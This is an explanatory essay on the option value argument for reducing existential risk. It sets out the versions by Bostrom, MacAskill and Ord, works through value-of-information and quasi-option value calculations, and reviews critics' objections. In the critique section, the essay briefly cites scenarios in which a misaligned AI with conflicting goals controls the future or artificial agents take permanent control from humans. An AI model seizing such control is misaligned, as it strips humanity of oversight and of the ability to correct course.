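# The option value argument for reducing existential risk, and how it relates to the value of information

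## The argument and who has made it

The option value argument is a case in moral philosophy for preventing human extinction. Its proponents aim it at people who doubt that humanity's future will be good. They reason that someone who does not know whether the world would be better with or without a human future should still want humanity to survive for now, because survivors can learn more about the question and act on the answer, and extinction is irreversible. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have each made a version of the argument.

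In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a loss that must be permanent. Extinction is the plainest case. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described two others that leave people alive, a planet so ruined that its survivors can never rebuild civilization and a "world in chains" under totalitarian rule. If that rule never ends, it is also an example of lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, so that what people learn later can't change them. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simpler definition of an existential catastrophe as human extinction.

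The argument also relies on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is good or right rather than about the facts. *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill's doctoral thesis (2014), gives the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members might know exactly how much the tax would cost people now and help people later, and still not know how to weigh one group against the other. MacAskill represents such doubts with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, so a person can have a credence of 0.8 in a moral view just as she can in a weather forecast.

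### Why anyone doubts that survival is good

Most people take it as obvious that human extinction would be terrible, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would certainly be terrible for the billions who died, many of them horribly. It is less clear whether losing the centuries of human life that would otherwise have followed would also be bad. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that even Derek Parfit, who did much to persuade philosophers that extinction matters, was tentative about this. Parfit asked whether the good in all of history would outweigh the suffering, and answered only that our descendants might make the future very good. David Benatar is far more pessimistic, and thinks it would be better if there were no more people, or any conscious life at all.

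One ground for doubt is the weight a person gives to suffering. Any long human future will contain both happiness and misery. On a downside-focused view, preventing suffering or other bads matters much more than creating goods, so a person who holds such a view may conclude that the misery outweighs the happiness. MacAskill cites G. E. Moore and Thomas Hurka as defenders of the general idea that preventing bads matters more than promoting goods. The extreme case is negative utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how little suffering they contain. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian would have to welcome a weapon that killed every human being instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that the objection is not valid as it stands, because other animals suffer too. Negative utilitarianism favours the end of everything that can suffer, not just of humans. An engineered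 pandemic that wiped out humanity would probably spare most distantly related species, and their suffering would go on.

Animals also raise a more direct worry. Todd May has argued that humans torment so many of them, and are so unlikely to stop, that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable. Some philosophers extend the worry to artificial minds, which future people might likewise treat as mere tools. Ord accepts much of the charge about animals but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Long Reflection* (2020), an excerpt from his book published in Root Quarterly, he counts the meat industry among the blights on the world that must end, and says we can end them "if we survive".

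The remaining doubts come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Many people hold that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, while creating a happy life does not make it better. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to favour extinction, because some future people are bound to be miserable and creating the happy ones would not make the world better. Mogensen argues that this conclusion does not follow.

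Suppose that in world A one person exists, with a lifetime welfare of 5. World B adds two people, each at 1, so their lives are just worth living. World C contains the same three people as B, but one of the newcomers is at −1 and the other at 5. C is plausibly better than B, since the same people exist and one gains more than the other loses. The asymmetry implies that A is not better than B, because B merely adds lives worth living. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, since C is better than B. So A is not better than C, even though C contains a life not worth living. The asymmetry therefore does not imply that a future is bad just because some of the lives in it are bad. But by parallel reasoning, adding happy lives can cancel out goods as well as bads, so someone who accepts the asymmetry may be unable to say that survival is better than extinction.

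Critical-level views leave a similar gap. On these views, a new life improves the world only if it goes better than some threshold, which most defenders set above the point where a life is barely worth living. A future full of modestly good lives could then count as a loss. MacAskill reports in a footnote that John Broome, who holds such a view, has said he does not know whether human extinction would be good or bad.

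### The four premises

It would be hard to be certain of any of these views, and equally hard to dismiss them all. The option value argument starts from that position. It has four premises:

1. We are uncertain whether it would be good for humanity to continue.
2. Extinction is irreversible, while survival is not.
3. Our descendants will know more than we do about whether humanity should continue.
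4. They will be able and willing to act on what they know.

If all four are true, survival has option value, which is the extra value of a choice that keeps a later decision open compared with one that closes it. The conclusion is that we have a reason to prevent extinction now, whichever way we currently lean on whether the future is worth having.

The uncertainty can be factual, about how much suffering the future will contain, or moral, about how much suffering should count. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that purely moral uncertainty affects what we ought to do. They could still accept a version of the argument that relied only on factual uncertainty, though it would lose much of its appeal to someone whose doubts are about ethics.

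Another intelligent species could conceivably evolve after human extinction, since the Earth may stay habitable for complex life for several hundred million years. Rozendal raises this possibility in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a critical discussion taken from a master's thesis, but grants that choosing extinction would still be irreversible, because nobody would be left to reconsider the choice in light of new evidence.

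The last two premises are about whether our descendants would make use of the option. Rozendal compares civilization to an asset. An asset normally has high option value when its owner may or may not need it later and could not get it back once it was gone. But the owner must also be able to choose later, with better information than she has today. If our descendants learned that the future was going to be dreadful and could do nothing about it, or did not care to, their knowledge would add nothing to the value of having kept them alive. Most of the dispute about the argument concerns this point.

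The option value argument is easy to confuse with a simpler and more familiar argument for preventing extinction, which appeals to expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The simpler argument is that the future could be so long and so good that this sum is enormous, and extinction would forfeit it. Ord presents this as his main reason for caring about existential risk. To illustrate it, he borrows a thought experiment from Parfit that compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, after which the survivors eventually rebuild, with one that kills everyone. The difference in deaths is comparatively small, but only the second war destroys humanity's entire future.

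The simpler argument requires the future to be good on balance. *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay that collects arguments on both sides, treats that as an assumption that needs defending. If the future is bad on balance, the simpler argument becomes an argument against preventing extinction. The option value argument does not reverse in the same way. Its proponents can concede that the future is bad on balance when we ignore people's ability to change course, and reply that people can respond to what they learn and so stop some of the bad futures. How much this helps depends on how many of the bad futures people would actually stop. A confident enough pessimist could accept every premise and still think the option was worth less than the suffering involved in waiting. An optimist can use both arguments, since the possibility of changing course makes a promising future even more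 valuable.

### Three versions

Bostrom makes his version of the argument briefly in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. In a passage that Rozendal quotes, he writes that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is "great option value" in keeping, and if possible strengthening, humanity's capacity to tell what is valuable and to direct the future towards it. He concludes that the best way to make a valuable future more likely is plausibly to ensure that there will be a later humanity with great powers and a propensity to use them wisely, which requires preventing any existential catastrophe.

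Bostrom therefore wants to preserve humanity's ability to find out what is valuable and its power to pursue it, which survival alone does not guarantee. People living under a permanent tyranny might have lost either one, so his reasoning covers lock-in as well as extinction. But preventing catastrophe is only necessary, not sufficient, for a wise and powerful humanity. Rozendal acknowledges that Bostrom claims only the necessity, but complains that the paper never considers what happens if humanity survives and turns out unwise. The passage also supports a weaker claim than Maxipok, Bostrom's better-known principle that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of altruists who care equally about all times. *Beyond Existential Risk (2026)* disputes that principle, arguing that there are many other ways to influence the long-term future. One could agree with that objection and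 still accept that preserving our ability to recognize value is worth a great deal.

MacAskill's version, from the following year, is narrower and more explicit. In a chapter on the value of moral philosophy, he asks what a decision-maker should be willing to give up for moral information. He counts as moral information any argument, experience, intuition or other thing that should change her credence in a moral claim. Keeping options open is a corollary, because if moral information is worth making sacrifices for, it is also worth avoiding choices that would make that information useless when it arrives.

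MacAskill applies this to extinction using three considerations. First, the stakes are very high. If humanity lasts as long as the median mammal species, another two million years, with ten billion lives per century, 200 trillion people are yet to come. Second, extinction is irreversible, whereas if we continue to exist "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future". Third, we should expect moral progress over the next few centuries, since we have made it in the past. MacAskill concludes that it would be better to prevent near-term extinction even if we thought extinction would be very good. He supports this with a numerical example in which a 300-year delay loses almost nothing compared with what humanity might gain by learning the answer.

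The argument depends heavily on the word "always", which is MacAskill's equivalent of the fourth premise. He does not argue for it, beyond remarking that a large reduction in population might be more realistic than voluntary extinction. He also applies the reasoning beyond extinction. He thinks that whenever one of two options is irreversible and we expect to make moral progress, we have an additional reason to take the reversible one, and he mentions fossil fuels, irreplaceable works of art and historic monuments as further cases. A large enough difference between the two options could still outweigh this reason.

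Ord raises the option value argument near the end of his second chapter, after making a similar argument. In the earlier argument, he admits some doubt about how strong our duties to the future are, but answers that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If we protect humanity and the duty turns out to be weak, we have wasted resources that could have gone to other good causes. If we neglect humanity and the duty turns out to be real, the failure is permanent. This may persuade a reader who is unsure how much the future matters, but not one who expects the future to be worse than no future at all, because she thinks wrongly protecting humanity would lead to all the suffering that follows, not just wasted resources.

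Ord therefore gives the pessimist two separate reasons to reduce existential risk. Some existential catastrophes, such as permanent global totalitarianism, would be terrible on anyone's view, so she should want to prevent those anyway. The deeper reason is that finding out whether humanity's future is worth having would be extremely valuable, and until we know much more about that, the best strategy is to keep humanity safe. He frames this as a point about the value of information, which is the expected value of deciding after learning something minus the expected value of deciding without it. This is strictly a different quantity from option value, but the information would be useless if humanity had already lost the chance to act on it.

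He then argues that our descendants may come to know more about many things besides the value of the future. We have hardly any experience of running a global civilization or looking after a planet, and ignorance and bias distort our view of what lies ahead. If all goes well, later generations will have had time to understand the world better and will be able to draw on a more just and mature civilization, so it would be wise to show some humility and leave the choices open for them. This fits closely with his definition of existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, by which he means all the futures that remain possible for it, including those that nobody yet has the means to bring about. Protecting that potential therefore means protecting a set of options. But the hope that later generations will choose more wisely depends on things going well in the meantime, which a pessimist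 is unlikely to grant without an argument.

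## How the value of information and option value enter the calculation

Ord frames his case in terms of the value of information, and MacAskill frames his in terms of keeping options open. The two quantities depend on different assumptions, but they are easy to confuse because they come out almost equal in MacAskill's extinction example. The difference is easier to see in an example with much lower stakes.

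### What a forecast is worth

Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, describes the value of a piece of information as the most that a rational person would give up to get it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show how to calculate it with the example of Jonny, an ice cream seller. Jonny has fifty cones and makes $1 on each one he sells. A stall by the beach costs $10 for the day. He will sell every cone if it is sunny and none if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Without a forecast, reserving the stall has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × (−$10) = $15. Staying at home is worth nothing, so he should reserve the stall.

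Now suppose Jonny can get a perfectly reliable forecast before he decides. If it predicts sun, he reserves the stall and makes $40. If it predicts rain, he stays at home and loses nothing. His expected profit is 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20, which is $5 more than before, so he should pay up to $5 for the forecast. It is still worth $5 to him if he can get it for free.

The whole $5 comes from the chance of rain, when the forecast saves Jonny the price of the stall. On a sunny day he would have reserved it anyway. If he expected to sell forty cones even in the rain, he would reserve the stall whatever the forecast was, so the forecast would be worth nothing to him. It would also be worth nothing if he were so lazy that he would never reserve the stall. Information has value in this sense only if it might change what a person does. (MacAskill and colleagues leave out other benefits, such as peace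 of mind.) Information is also worth more when the stakes are higher. If every sum in the example were ten times larger, the forecast would be worth $50.

As far as MacAskill and colleagues know, decision analysts had only used this method for information about facts. They argue that it should work for moral information too, and give the example of a charitable foundation with $10 million to spend. Its leader could fund malaria prevention, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or a campaign that would get 380 million hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value. She thinks there is a 1% chance that improving the life of one hen is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life, in which case the campaign is worth 3.8 million years. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should fund malaria prevention.

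If she could find out the truth about hens first, there would be a 99% chance that she would keep her plan and a 1% chance that she would switch and do additional good equivalent to 3.7 million years of healthy life. The information is worth 1% of that, or 37,000 years of healthy life. Malaria prevention provides a year of healthy life for $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer, on top of the $10 million she then spends.

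The general formula, slightly rearranged from theirs, is:

Value of information = Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) · max[Σᵢ C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) · CWᵢ(A)] − max[Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) · CWᵢ(A)]

Here C is the decision-maker's credence, the Tᵢ are the moral theories she takes seriously, and the Iⱼ are the different things she might learn. CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to theory Tᵢ. Each maximum is over the options open to her. The first term is the expected value of choosing after learning something, and the second is the expected value of choosing now. MacAskill and colleagues note that the formula assumes a perfectly rational agent who does what she concludes she ought to do, an assumption that not every future generation will meet.

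The formula also requires a common scale for the different moral theories, without which the value of finding out which theory is true is undefined. The foundation's leader can do the calculation only because a year of human life has the same value on both of her views about hens. Harris doubts that theories can always be compared in this way, and concludes that the method has to be applied to moral uncertainty case by case.

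### MacAskill's extinction example

MacAskill avoids the problem of scale by assuming that each new life counts for one unit of value, whether positive or negative. He also supposes that we have a credence of 0.8 that creating new people is bad and 0.2 that it is good. With 200 trillion (2×10¹⁴) people still to come, the expected benefit of letting humanity die out now is (0.8 − 0.2) × 2×10¹⁴ = 1.2×10¹⁴ units. Someone who had to make a final decision today should therefore choose extinction.

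But suppose that humanity continues for 300 years and that research during that time settles the question. About 3×10¹⁰ people will live in those years. Someone whose credence is 0.8 that new lives are bad should expect an 80% chance of finding out that they are. Humanity would then stop, and the delay would have done 3×10¹⁰ units of harm, which is an expected loss of 2.4×10¹⁰. If research instead finds that new lives are good, which has a 20% chance, humanity continues and gains the 2×10¹⁴ units that extinction would have forfeited. That is an expected gain of 4×10¹³, more than 1,600 times the expected loss.

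Most of that ratio is due to time. Three hundred years is a tiny part of the two million that MacAskill allows for, so waiting puts little at risk compared with what it might save. The precise credences hardly matter, because on the same figures waiting is worthwhile unless the credence that new lives are good falls below about 1 in 6,700. The assumption that a good life and a bad life count equally matters more, because someone with a strongly downside-focused view will reject it. If a bad life counted for 2,000 times as much as a good one, the expected cost of waiting would exceed the expected gain. The example also counts only new lives, so it ignores the harm that extinction would do to people already alive.

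### Taking away one assumption at a time

MacAskill's example assumes that the research succeeds and that humanity can stop if the answer is bad. Removing each assumption in turn shows what it contributes. MacAskill doesn't do this himself, so the table is only an illustration based on his figures. It sets the value of extinction now at zero, so a positive number means survival is better than immediate extinction.

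| What happens if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|
| It learns the answer after 300 years and can stop | about +4×10¹³ |
| It learns nothing and stops after 300 years | −1.8×10¹⁰ |
| It learns the answer but cannot stop | −1.2×10¹⁴ |
| It learns nothing and cannot stop | −1.2×10¹⁴ |

If humanity learns nothing and then stops, 3×10¹⁰ people will have lived, each new life with an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the delay will have achieved nothing. If humanity learns the answer but cannot stop, the expected value is the same as if it had learned nothing, because the answer comes too late to change the decision.

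Even if nobody learns anything, the ability to stop limits the expected loss to 1.8×10¹⁰ instead of 1.2×10¹⁴. But it gives a pessimist no reason to prefer survival. If she already thinks humanity should stop, and expects never to learn anything that would change her mind, she does best to choose extinction at once. In this case, therefore, the option justifies waiting only if she might learn something that would change her mind, and information has value only if there is still an option to act on it.

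Suppose an optimist reverses these credences, giving 0.8 to the view that new lives are good. Survival is then worth 1.2×10¹⁴ even if nobody learns the answer or is able to stop. Learning the answer and being able to stop raises this to about 1.6×10¹⁴. The gain of about 4×10¹³ is as large as the pessimist's, but it changes only the pessimist's mind, because the optimist already had sufficient reason to prevent extinction.

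### Quasi-option value

Economists thinking about wilderness had studied the same structure forty years before MacAskill's thesis. According to Graham-Tomasi's survey *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), Burton Weisbrod introduced the term "option value" even earlier, in 1964, for the additional value of keeping a good available when future supply or demand is uncertain. Later research traced Weisbrod's option value to risk aversion, and it has little to do with learning.

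In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a planner choosing whether to preserve or develop an area of wild land, where development would be irreversible and the benefits of preservation were uncertain. They showed that the prospect of learning more about those benefits gives preservation extra value, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. They called this quasi-option value. The OECD credits the idea to them and to Claude Henry, who also published on irreversible decisions in 1974.

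Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the model. There are two periods, and the planner finds out how valuable development and preservation would be at the start of the second. If she develops the land in the first period, what she learns makes no difference, because the land stays developed. If she preserves it, she can choose again. A planner who expects to learn will count on getting the better of the two outcomes in each possible case. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning will replace the uncertain benefits with their averages and pick whichever average is higher. The difference is the quasi-option value:

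Quasi-option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E stands for expected value, and both terms refer to the second period. The calculation is the same as in the ice-cream example, with the added condition that the planner has not already developed the land. Fisher therefore describes quasi-option value as a conditional value of information.

He also compares it with a theory of investment that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published in 1994. In their model, a firm must decide whether to build a factory without knowing whether the price of its product will rise or fall. The firm may do better to wait, and the option value is the value of being able to do so. Fisher shows that the two models are formally equivalent. The option to postpone and the information gained by waiting are each valuable only because the firm has the other. In MacAskill's example, extinction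 corresponds to developing the land or building the factory.

One mistake the economists' debate helps to prevent is assuming that a positive option value is enough to justify preventing extinction. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argue that the economist A. Myrick Freeman confused quasi-option value with the overall net benefit of preservation. In their model, the prospect of learning can never count against preservation, because a planner who learns more can always do what she would have done anyway. But the immediate benefits of development may still outweigh the value of learning. Arrow and Fisher had also said that an irreversible action can be the right one. In the extinction example, waiting would be a mistake if the next 300 years were so bad that their disvalue exceeded 4×10¹³ units.

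The other mistake is counting option value twice. Fisher and Hanemann treat quasi-option value as a correction for analysts who ignore learning, so an analyst who has allowed for learning from the start does not need it. Similarly, a person who estimates the value of humanity's future by considering how later generations would respond to what they learn has already included the option value and shouldn't add it again.

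### When the two quantities are equal

Conrad (1979), in *Information, Option, and Existence Value*, related option value to the expected value of perfect information, which he considered a more fundamental concept. He developed the connection in *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (1980). Graham-Tomasi describes two ways to understand quasi-option value. It can be the benefit of using information instead of ignoring it, which is how Conrad understood it, or the tax on development that would lead a planner who ignores the information to make the right choice. The two amounts are the same when the choice is all-or-nothing, but they can differ when the planner can develop any fraction of the land, because the right tax depends on the value of preserving one more acre and not on the total value of the information.

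Graham-Tomasi adds that when partial development is possible and the model has no further restrictions, the prospect of better information does not always favour more preservation, and the tax may even be negative. Extinction is all-or-nothing, so the simple case fits it well. But the equality may not hold for MacAskill's alternative, a large reduction in population, because that is a matter of degree.

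Option value and the value of information can differ slightly even in an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although the value of information sets a bound on it. The extinction figures show why. Learning the answer is worth 3.9994×10¹³ for a humanity that will survive the next 300 years in any case. The prospect of learning it is worth slightly less, 3.9976×10¹³, for someone who could also choose extinction today, because she has to accept 300 years of probably bad lives to get it. The difference, 1.8×10¹⁰ in the second row of the table, is negligible here but would grow if the waiting period were longer or worse.

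All of this assumes that a planner can learn without taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann discuss an exception in which an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. If people can only learn about development by doing some of it, the case for development is stronger. Extinction is the opposite case, since nobody learns anything from it. Graham-Tomasi notes that when preservation itself helps people learn, the argument for preserving is stronger than in the basic model.

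### Buying information and keeping options

MacAskill and colleagues based their chapter on moral information partly on MacAskill's thesis. They kept its examples of a foundation and of a student choosing a career, but left out the section on option value and extinction. The chapter therefore covers only one of the thesis's two practical lessons, that people should be willing to pay for moral information. The omission is only weak evidence that they had lost confidence in the option value argument, since Ord published his own version in *The Precipice* the same year.

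Gathering information means spending money or time on research. In the career example, a student called Sophie can become a lawyer and support her family, or work for a charity and save lives abroad. She is 95% confident that helping her family is a hundred times more important than giving strangers the same benefit, and 5% confident that the two matter equally. If she had forty years in total, she should be willing to spend just over sixteen of them studying ethics, provided that this would give her a definite answer. MacAskill and colleagues do not think it would take that long. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its income on directly addressing what we ought to do, and conclude that more research on this question is among the most important moral priorities of our time.

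Keeping an option open means avoiding an irreversible step and giving up whatever that step would have brought. A planner who preserves a forest, for example, gives up the timber. Hardly anyone is planning human extinction, so keeping humanity's options open mostly means spending resources to guard against pandemics, nuclear war and the other dangers that MacAskill lists. That work does not necessarily teach anyone whether the future is worth having, and progress in ethics will not prevent an asteroid impact. A person who accepts the option value argument therefore needs both risk reduction and ethical research, though a later generation can take up the research if this one neglects it.

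## Whether future people would learn the right thing and act on it

In MacAskill's example, waiting is worthwhile because researchers find the right answer and humanity acts on it. Critics of the option value argument mostly dispute these two assumptions. They argue that in the futures a pessimist worries about, people would probably not find the right answer, or would not act on it if they did.

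### What our descendants would need

Brauner and Grosse-Holz set out this objection in detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), although they support preventing extinction on other grounds. They consider leaving later generations the decision whether to settle space, while MacAskill's version concerns voluntary extinction. They focus on space because they think nearly all the value or disvalue of the long-term future lies in scenarios where our descendants settle it, since those scenarios contain by far the most beings. Staying on Earth is a much milder step than voluntary extinction, so if we can't rely on people to take even that step, the objection is stronger against MacAskill's version.

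Leaving the decision to later people helps only if they would decide better than we would, judged by the values we would hold after careful reflection. They might have better values, understand better what settling space would be like, or be less selfish and better coordinated. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to know more, reason better and coordinate better than us. They also think our descendants will have better values in a considerable fraction of futures. We find many of our ancestors' moral views disgusting, and every generation tends to think its own views are obviously correct, so we should expect later people to revise ours too.

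They are more doubtful about whether people would follow through, and compare the problem to sticking to a diet. A decision not to settle space might go against strong economic incentives. It would also have to bind everyone, since a single group that left anyway could defeat it. People would turn space down for moral reasons only if their values, understanding and self-control all passed a threshold, which may be high. Modest progress therefore creates no option value. If a society knew that settling space would be a disaster but could not stop one determined group from launching, the knowledge would not help it.

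### Where the bad futures come from

People who met all these conditions would probably have settled space fairly decently anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the disvalue to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with ours. Such agents would make worse decisions than we would.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose we are equally likely, on reflection, to adopt a downside-focused view or a balanced one that also values creating good things. Suppose also that the future is equally likely to belong to indifferent actors or to good ones who share our reflective values. Settling space then has the following values, relative to zero for not settling it.

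| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Downside-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | +100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. The option changes only the top right-hand cell, where good actors discover that the downside-focused view is correct and stay at home, so −10 becomes 0. The average rises to −1.25, which is still worse than not settling space. If someone would reliably stop in all three bad cases, the average would be +25. The actual option therefore adds 2.5 units out of a possible 28.75, because the −100 is in a future where nobody would use the option.

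Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled these considerations. When the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, option value came to 0.07. The units are arbitrary, so this result is meaningful only relative to the interval. If the value of the future follows a normal distribution centred on zero, an option that people always used correctly would be worth about 0.22, so the modelled option prevents roughly a third of the expected harm. This is more than in their invented example, and they describe option value as "probably fairly moderate", with a lot of uncertainty. The model can't show how often bad futures would contain people willing to stop them, because that is one of its inputs.

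Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, makes the same point with a pair of two-by-two tables. Each sorts future humanity by whether it is able to change course significantly and whether it would be motivated to do so if its prospects looked bad. Ability includes coordination as well as physical power. The first table shows that option value exists only where people are both able and motivated. The second shows that bad futures are mostly to be expected in the other cases, especially where people are powerful but unwise or badly coordinated. Rozendal allows that a wise and powerful humanity might still have good reason to think extinction was best, or that a small group of altruists might be able to bring it about safely. But these exceptions also require that there be no better way to improve the future, and a wise and powerful humanity would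 usually have one.

Gloor (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. Gloor responds to the argument that a credence of 1–20% in views that also value creating good things is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority, because our descendants can always hold back if the downside-focused view turns out to be right. MacAskill's pessimist, with her credence of 0.2, is at the top of that range. Gloor replies that this strategy guarantees people will follow a downside-focused morality only when it is least needed. If careful altruists control the future, they will already have prevented most bad outcomes. Most expected suffering comes from futures in which events pass a point of no return by accident and compassionate people never gain control.

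*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (Oswald-Drummond, 2023) collects these criticisms and applies them to s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Oswald-Drummond argues that people in a dystopia are unlikely to be able to reflect carefully and agree to stop, and asks, "If they did, why would these worlds be so dystopian?" The post also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni on two ways humanity could lose the option. If people settled distant star systems before thinking hard enough about ethics, the distances could make coordination very difficult. Artificial agents might also take control from humans permanently. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* adds that civilization has no easy "off switch" even now, and that advanced technology such as self-replicating space probes would make it even harder to stop.

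These critics are persuasive about futures that are bad because of who controls them. But a future can also be bad because morality turns out to be more pessimistic than most people think. If creating new people really is wrong, even a kind, prosperous and well-run civilization could have a bad future, but its people might well listen to a good argument. MacAskill's example is of this kind, because the only uncertainty is whether a new life has positive or negative value. The strength of the option value argument therefore depends on why a person is pessimistic. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value is larger when a person's doubts about the future are mainly moral. If she instead expects later people not to be altruistic, they think option value gives her no reason to leave the decision to those people.

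### How reliable people would have to be

MacAskill's example can show how reliably future people must learn the right thing and act on it for the argument to work. The calculations below keep his figures (a credence of 0.8 that new lives are bad, and 2×10¹⁴ people to come) but ignore the small loss from the 300-year delay. They again assign immediate extinction a value of zero.

Suppose first that humanity always acts on its verdict, but the verdict is right only with probability r, whichever view is true. If new lives are good, humanity correctly continues with probability r. If they are bad, it wrongly continues with probability 1 − r. The value of survival is then

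2×10¹⁴ × [0.2r − 0.8(1 − r)] = 2×10¹⁴ × (r − 0.8).

So r must be greater than 0.8. This threshold equals the pessimist's credence because she already has an 80% chance of being right if she chooses extinction today. A verdict that is right 90% of the time makes survival worth 2×10¹³, half of what MacAskill's perfect research provides. At 70%, survival is worth −2×10¹³.

Now suppose that the research is perfect, but that if the future is bad, people stop it only with probability q. Survival is worth

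2×10¹⁴ × [0.2 − 0.8(1 − q)] = 2×10¹⁴ × (0.8q − 0.6),

which is positive only if q is greater than 0.75. The threshold depends heavily on how pessimistic she is. For someone with a credence of 0.6 that the future is bad, q need only exceed a third, but at 0.9 it must exceed about 0.89. The two kinds of failure also add up. If people reach the right verdict 90% of the time and act on a verdict to stop 90% of the time, survival is worth only 6×10¹², about a seventh of MacAskill's figure.

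The probability q is the chance that people would stop *given that the future is bad*, so it shouldn't be estimated from how wise or well coordinated future people will be on average. Suppose people would be able and willing to stop in 80% of all possible futures. If that share is the same among good and bad futures, q is 0.8 and survival is worth 8×10¹². But suppose the share is still 80% overall and includes every good future. Good futures then account for 20 of the 80 percentage points, which leaves 60 for the bad futures. Bad futures have a total probability of 80%, so q is 0.75 and survival is worth nothing. Rozendal's tables describe a correlation like this between good futures and the ability and will to stop, and a strong enough one would defeat the option value argument even if people were usually very capable.

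A pessimist whose doubts are purely moral has less reason to expect the correlation. But she could still doubt that people would stop, because a comfortable civilization might be very reluctant to end itself over an argument in population ethics.

### Learning without certainty

MacAskill considers the objection that moral philosophy never provides certainty. He replies that it doesn't need to, because waiting puts only about 0.02% of the lives at stake, whereas he estimates a more than 1% chance that we will change our moral view in that time. As an example of how much arguments can change someone's mind, he says he went from being very confident that eating factory-farmed animals for pleasure is permissible to very confident that it is seriously wrong.

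His reply works if people who have learned nothing useful act on the pessimist's current best guess and stop. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that research will settle the question, and that humanity otherwise ends itself after 300 years. The chance of learning that new lives are good is still worth about 4×10¹¹, more than ten times the expected loss from the delay. But humanity continues by default, and stopping would take an extraordinary collective effort. If humanity carries on whenever research is inconclusive, the same 1% chance leaves survival with an expected value of about −1.2×10¹⁴, almost as bad as never learning anything.

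Rozendal doubts that we will learn much soon. Information about the value of the future might be extremely valuable, but trying to get it is worth far less because it is so hard to find. Every known theory of population ethics has implications that a significant share of ethicists find unacceptable, and many proofs show that no theory can satisfy all the conditions people want. This is a good reason not to expect an answer within a generation, but it matters less over the periods MacAskill has in mind. Even a wait of 3,000 years would have an expected loss of only 1.8×10¹¹, provided people could still change course at the end.

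A different objection is that there may be no moral truth to learn. MacAskill answers that the argument needs only a minimal form of moral realism, in which moral claims can be true or false and people can have better or worse evidence about them. Someone who thinks morality depends on what she would want if she were fully rational can still be mistaken about what she would want, and can learn more about it. MacAskill thinks she should be more optimistic about making progress than a realist, since she is only trying to work out her own values. Nobody should be certain that there are no moral facts, given how much would be at stake if there were.

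This is a better defence of studying ethics for oneself than of leaving a decision to one's descendants. If morality depends on each person's deepest values, later generations may work out theirs perfectly and still reach an answer that we would reject even after our own reflection. MacAskill comes close to saying this in a footnote, where he notes that the view that best fits one person's fundamental desires may be very different from the one that best fits other people's. On his subjectivist's account, information becomes easier to get, but other people's discoveries become less useful to her.

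### When someone else makes the choice

Writers appear to disagree about whether option value can be negative, but mostly they are making different comparisons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the kind they discuss is very unlikely to be negative. Rozendal calls option value "neither clearly positive, nor big", and a reader commenting on Oswald-Drummond's post points out that keeping options open includes keeping open the option of losing control and causing a worst-case future.

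If the person choosing later shares our aims and reasons well, survival with a later choice is no worse in expectation than survival without one, just as better information never counts against preserving wild land in Fisher and Hanemann's model. She would know how far to trust her evidence. If her research were right only 70% of the time, a favourable result would raise the credence that new lives are good from 0.2 to only about 0.37, so she would still stop. Survival is worth −2×10¹³ in the calculation above only because people there act on a research result that is too unreliable to justify it.

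Even when the option to stop helps, survival can still be worse than extinction. Suppose that q is 0.5. Survival is then worth −4×10¹³ to the pessimist, compared with −1.2×10¹⁴ if nobody could stop. The option adds 8×10¹³, but she would still prefer extinction.

The guarantee in the first comparison also fails if the people making the choice have different aims or worse judgement. Rozendal notes that a small group could use the option to end a future that was going to be wonderful. That possibility matters most to an optimist. If her credence that new lives are good is 0.8, survival without any later choice is worth 1.2×10¹⁴. If humanity instead follows a verdict that is right 70% of the time, the value falls to 1×10¹⁴, because people will sometimes end a good future by mistake. She favours preventing extinction in either case, but she might prefer that nobody had the option to end the future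 later.

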